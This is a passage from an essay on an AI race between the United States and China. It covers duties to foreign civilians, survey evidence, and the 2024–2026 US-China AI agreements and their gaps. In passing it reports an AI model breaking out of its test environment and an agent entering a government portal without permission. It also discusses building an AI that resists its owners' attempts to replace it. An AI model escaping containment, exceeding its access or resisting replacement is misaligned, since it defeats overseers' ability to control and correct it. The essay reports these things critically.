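People may accept a duty not to harm foreigners in peacetime and abandon it in a war. The best-known evidence is *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Sagan and Valentino. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story that recreated the choice of August 1945 (Stanford News (2017)). In the story, Iran attacks an American warship, and the war that follows has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can order an invasion that will probably kill 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the bombing is a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 (War on the Rocks).

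*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports that 60% approved of the nuclear attack both when it would kill 100,000 civilians and when it would kill 2 million, and that 67% approved of the conventional attack. Fewer than half preferred the attack that would kill 2 million, but just over 59% would support a president who ordered it, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

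If people had cared only about the number of deaths, and ignored the Iranians an invasion would kill, approving of 2 million deaths to save 20,000 soldiers would imply a w below 0.01, while approving of 100,000 deaths would imply only a w below 0.2. Support was the same in both cases, so most people were probably not weighing lives this way. Some justified the attack as retribution, or held Iranian civilians partly responsible.

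Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question with some changes and reached a more optimistic conclusion. About 80% of their respondents agreed that it is always wrong to target civilians, and 80% knew that it is a war crime. Of those who knew it was a war crime, 45% still chose to strike the city, compared with 72% of those who didn't know (OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*). Asking people to think about law and ethics beforehand made them much less likely to choose the strike, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches. *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, investigates whether surveys of this kind weaken people's respect for the laws of war.

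Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Their figures support this only weakly, since 45% of four fifths and 72% of the remaining fifth come to about half of all respondents. The effect of the reminder better supports the claim that many people's views depend on what they have just been thinking about.

These surveys weren't about AI. In an AI race, unlike in the story, nobody has attacked anybody, no soldiers are dying, and a catastrophe would kill Americans too. The results therefore can't show how much risk Americans would impose on China in peacetime, or what the Chinese public would accept. But they suggest that if sabotage led to war, an American government that wanted to ignore its duties to Chinese civilians could probably find substantial public support.

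### Risk without consent

An AI race endangers foreigners even if no one means to hurt them, much like the factory fumes in Goodin's example. Goodin's nuclear example is a closer parallel. American law capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million for each accident. If the Fermi reactor near Detroit had spread radiation into Canada, the cap would not have limited what Canadians could claim under international law. In the same way, Congress might be entitled to accept a risk from AI on behalf of Americans, but it can't accept that risk on behalf of Canadians. It also couldn't compensate them after an extinction, so any consent would have to come beforehand.

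A rule against every risk imposed without consent would be far too strict, since it would ground aircraft and close power stations near borders, so the difficult question is where to set the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set it at three in a million for the danger that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. With today's population, that risk means about 25,000 expected deaths. A 10% risk of killing everyone means 830 million, almost 800 million of them outside the United States. A moderate nationalist who would never kill that many foreigners for an advantage should find that gamble hard to justify, and on this point sides firmly with the cosmopolitan.

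A supporter of racing can answer that taking the risk is defensive, because a rival would otherwise dominate the country. That may justify some danger to the rival, but it is a much weaker justification for endangering bystanders such as Brazilians and Nigerians, who threaten nobody. However, only the added risk counts against the racer. If the rival's project would have been just as dangerous, winning the race leaves the bystanders no worse off.

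### Could the losing side trust a promise?

Suppose one country wins the AI race safely and can rule the other permanently. A nationalist who recognises no duties to foreigners has no objection. A cosmopolitan would almost always object, but might hesitate if the conquered people ended up richer and safer. A moderate nationalist has a further reason to object, and so may be stricter than the cosmopolitan. Someone who thinks a nation should govern itself can't easily deny self-government to the Chinese or the Americans.

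Permanent dominance may not be possible. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though its population is only 7% of America's and its economy is tiny. He thinks AI is unlikely to change this, because he doubts that it could reliably find a rival's nuclear weapons and a disarming strike would need thousands of untested steps to go right. Hendrycks and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that AI might also make it possible to stop missiles in flight. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller notes in the same collection, so China may fear an American superintelligence even if Fearon is right.

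The United States could promise to treat the Chinese people well after winning. In the earlier race example, a state that expected a rival's victory to cut the value of its people's lives to 0.2 would accept a total risk of up to 82% to win. If China thought the United States was 90% likely to keep a promise to hold that value at 0.9, China's limit would fall to 25%. Like a promise to share the gains, this promise could make Americans safer if China believed it.

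But the winner would again have little reason to keep its word. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once other countries could no longer put pressure on it. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that American assurances would reassure Russia. Even a sincere president could lose the next election, and the successor might not keep the promise. A promise would be somewhat more believable if the American public respected duties not to harm, but Sagan and Valentino's survey would give a Chinese official little reassurance that it does.

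Delaney considers building the promise into the AI. Developers could instruct it never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. China would have to verify these instructions, and the United States might refuse to accept such a strict limit. An AI that resists its owners' attempts to replace it is also less safe, because it is harder to correct if it goes wrong.

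Leaving the loser some power of its own may be more practical. Delaney notes that even a dominant United States might leave China alone if a confrontation would interrupt profitable trade, or if a few surviving Chinese nuclear weapons still threatened American cities. An American promise would be easier to believe if China could punish the United States for breaking it, but the United States would have to accept that some of its cities remained at risk.

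## What have the United States and China agreed to, and what have they refused?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risk, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had committed to slowing AI development, and they could hardly trust each other's promises about what would follow an AI race.

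| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side could show that it complies |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To resume government talks on AI | Almost all the details |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
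| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should be involved in major military decisions | What counts as "involved" and "major" |

A government that gives no weight to foreigners (w = 0) could sign everything in the middle column, because each promise requires it to give up little and protects its own citizens if the other side keeps it.

### From nuclear weapons to a dialogue

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva the following May. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes a polite session that produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American controls on chip exports.

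The first real result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither leader had an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision. It is also very hard to verify, since outsiders can't tell whether an officer or a program gives the order. It is probably most useful inside each government, where officials can cite it to argue against automating a launch.

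After President Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in the dialogue, and the two governments argued mostly about chips. Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume the talks. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, before the White House had made a formal statement. Trump told Fox News that some guardrails were possible but hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

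Former American officials defended the talks on purely national grounds. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, calls dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Dialogue lets Americans see where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable, and Chu mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities as well as understanding them. This is a clear w = 0 argument for talking. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible, so it is a stronger case for holding meetings than for expecting to learn much from them.

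### The incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Negotiators from both countries had discussed AI and trade the weekend before, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

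People compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Prescott cited reports that the channel might just be an understanding that Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer their phones in a crisis. Prescott thought the summit might be remembered as a fatal blunder.

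The missing threshold matters because AI incidents are common. Prescott cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved unexpectedly. If governments reported all of them, there would be too many reports to read, but if each government decides for itself which cases are serious, it can keep quiet about any that embarrass it. In the Hugging Face break-in, one American company's actions harmed another, so the United States might well have decided that the incident did not concern China. A channel between Washington and Beijing also does nothing for Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government portal without permission in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

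The two governments were willing to be precise about trade. The White House said that at the same summit China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides kept working towards lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. Coal, however, is much easier to measure than AI safety. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful than Prescott. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable. The two governments could still agree on rules for the phone line, but the first serious incident may happen before they do.

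### People in military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods would go further than the incident channel because it could make each country's models safer before an incident occurred.

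Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he describes it in three ways:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
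- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the other two would apply only to something like an invasion or a large missile strike. The promise is also weaker than the Lima one, in which Biden and Xi spoke of human control. A person who presses "approve" on a plan that no one has had time to read is arguably "involved" without being in control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

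The agreement still covers a danger that the Lima statement left out, since a war between the two countries would probably start with conventional weapons. A self-interested government has good reason to want the agreement as protection against accidental escalation, but it also has a reason to cheat if automation would help it win. Neither country can inspect the other's command software, so the agreement will probably hold only as long as generals on both sides distrust automation anyway.

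Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions no agreement on sharing test methods. The next opportunity to reach one is the G20 summit of large economies in Florida on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December, Trump said that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Tariffs may take up much of the meeting, since the fate of the trade truce also depends on it.

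### What they refused

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. After meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

Trump had been blunter at the United Nations on 22 September. Prescott reports that he compared worries about AI safety to other supposed hoaxes, such as climate change, and said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The news agency IANS reports that he opposed AI curbs again at the APEC summit in November while acknowledging that AI had risks. News reports differ over whether he rejected "globalist" or "robust" regulation there. Rejecting "globalist" regulation would mean objecting to foreigners making the rules, while rejecting "robust" regulation would mean objecting to strict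 rules whoever makes them. The UN speech contains both objections, because Trump also promised to encourage AI rather than "rein it in".

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best China could buy with a licence. He added that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

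The administration may see no conflict between the chip rules and the talks. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and Xi apparently accepted the agreement three days after the new rules, which supports Bessent's claim. A larger deal would probably be more fragile. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that more curbs will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If China made its own advanced chips, it would be harder to slow down by force and to monitor through chip sales, which would make a verified joint delay more difficult later.

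Neither leader has offered such a delay. In a Brussels Times opinion article, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concluded from the September summit that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down.

### One agreement, two texts

The two governments described the September agreement in nearly the same words, as a side-by-side comparison in ChinaTechNews shows, but the Americans called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese government's English text used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). If the two sides can differ over what they agreed to call the technology,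 they could easily differ over what counts as an incident.

The texts also differ on timing, probably because of loose drafting. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised it "in November 2026".

The larger contrast is that Chinese officials justified the talks in cosmopolitan terms and American officials in nationalist terms, though the dialogue would do the same thing for both countries. In May, a Chinese spokesperson said the two countries should work together so that AI would contribute to the "common welfare of the international community" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). That month Trump talked about how far ahead the United States was, and Bessent called it the undisputed leader.

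### What does Xi want from shared rules?

In Washington, Xi said that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He also proposed that they work together to guard against its misuse. Xi again called for cooperation on AI as Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

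Some evidence suggests that these aims are cosmopolitan. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, with rules based on broad consensus rather than the wishes of a few countries. This would give a say to countries that have no chance of winning the AI race, and it fits China's decision to found an AI organisation that poorer countries could join. A government that cared only about beating the United States would also have little need to raise the issue of human control.

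The evidence for national advantage is stronger. China is behind in AI, so it gains from rules that restrain the leader. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Xi was trying to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Consensus rules would also suit China because it has many partners in the UN, and its influence there grows as the United States withdraws. Werbach expected this in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), but added that the international bodies themselves might lose influence. Chinese state media and commentators described the new partnerships with 28 countries as a gain in the AI race, and said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared falling behind.

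Both readings can be true, since a government may sincerely want AI under human control and also see that saying so wins it friends. We could tell which motive is stronger only if China had to choose between them, for instance by deciding whether to accept a limit that protected everybody but kept China in second place. So far its leaders seem to have favored national advantage. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed the warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. They may have believed this, so their response doesn't prove that they are indifferent to foreigners. But there is no clear case of China giving something up for the rest of the world's safety, and national advantage is enough to explain what it has done.

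### The White House Accord

The United States has done more at home than it has promised abroad. On 29 September, a week after Trump's UN speech, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the new name for AI but did not change AI's legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

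On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the Accord. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

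The Accord is the kind of domestic measure that a self-interested government should adopt alone. It has weaknesses, though none comes from neglecting foreigners. A company that dislikes the standards can leave, and the companies will hire their own auditors. The auditors are also due to start a month before the minimum standards are due. This gives them time to learn how each company works, but until February they may have little to hold a company to except its own rules.

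The administration had already tried a firmer approach in the summer, when it restricted the release of Fable, an Anthropic model, but it soon lifted the restrictions. In May, Bessent had praised the companies for doing everything voluntarily and said that the government didn't want to stifle innovation. So the United States has done much less than national interest alone could justify, even where it needs nobody else's agreement. Rivalry with China can't fully explain this, because outside auditors with real powers would probably reduce American companies' lead only slightly.

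### Why so little?

At least four explanations fit this record. They differ in the details, but all of them predict no slowdown and some agreements that require little sacrifice.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| Low belief in the danger | Leaders dismiss the risk, act on familiar threats such as terrorism, and do more after a frightening event |
| Mistrust | Each side suspects a trick, and talks about limits fail over inspections |
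| Industry pressure | AI companies oppose limits, and chip companies get the sales they want |
| Partiality | Governments neglect dangers that fall on third countries |

The explanation that leaders doubt AI will cause a catastrophe fits Washington best. Trump called the fear of one a "sick conspiracy", and Bessent has talked mainly about non-state actors, cyberattacks and military accidents, which people can worry about without believing in a rogue superintelligence. The timing mostly fits too, since the talks revived a month after Mythos appeared. But OpenAI paused training its most capable models around the time of the September summit because one had broken out of its test environment, and the leaders still agreed to nothing stronger than a phone line. Either the incident didn't change their minds about the danger, or something else was holding them back.

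Beliefs about risk also matter more than partiality in the earlier race example, which valued a joint delay at 0.95. A cosmopolitan American who put the risk from a race at 2% and didn't mind who won would value the race at 0.98 and turn down the delay. An American nationalist with a w of 0 who put the risk at 20% would want the delay, provided China complied. Refusing to slow down is therefore weak evidence that a government cares only about its own people.

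Trump's stated reason was American leadership, which suggests high enmity as well as low belief. That combination supports racing only if he is confident of winning. At a 2% risk, a state with an enmity of 0.8 would prefer racing to delay only if it were about 96% sure of winning. Trump talks as if he were that sure. In May he said three times in a few minutes that the United States was leading "by a lot". That confidence is hard to justify with a lead of roughly a year or less. He could be much less confident and still prefer to race if he thought a delay would only postpone the same race.

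Mistrust seems to explain more of China's behaviour. A country that is behind and unsure of winning should welcome a delay even if it thinks the risk is low, but Chinese leaders treated Amodei's proposal as a trap. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* quotes Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying Chinese strategists are wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country. They remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century, and fear a deal that would lock China into second place. A government with these fears would value a delay that froze the present ranking at much less than 0.95.

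Americans are suspicious too. Trump thought the warnings about AI were meant to help China, nearly the opposite of what Chinese leaders thought. In the weeks before the Beijing summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale" (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). American diplomats also remember that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. If either side could suspend an incident channel during a dispute over Taiwan, the channel might be unavailable when it was most needed.

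Still, mistrust can't be the whole explanation. If it were, at least one side would probably have proposed a limit, and the talks would have broken down over how to check it. The talks don't seem to have got that far. Trump's remark about leaving AI where it is doesn't sound like it came from a leader who had offered a verified delay and been refused.

Industry pressure explains the refusals less well than many might expect. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have all called for tighter regulation of the most advanced AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, quotes Anthropic in favour of a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI's chief scientist has also written in favour of a coordinated slowdown. The November chip rules hurt Nvidia's sales. Companies may say something different in private, however, and their leaders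 also cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep building. Industry pressure is easier to see in domestic policy, where the Accord contains only terms that six of the largest companies were willing to accept.

García Herrero points out that the rest of the world is not part of the conversation, and partiality best explains why the agreements leave it out. The incident channel connects the two countries most likely to cause a catastrophe, but the others that would suffer from one get no warning through it. Talks between two governments are simpler than talks among 190, which may be reason enough to start with two. But it is a poor reason not to pass on a warning, which would take almost no effort once the two governments had shared it with each other.
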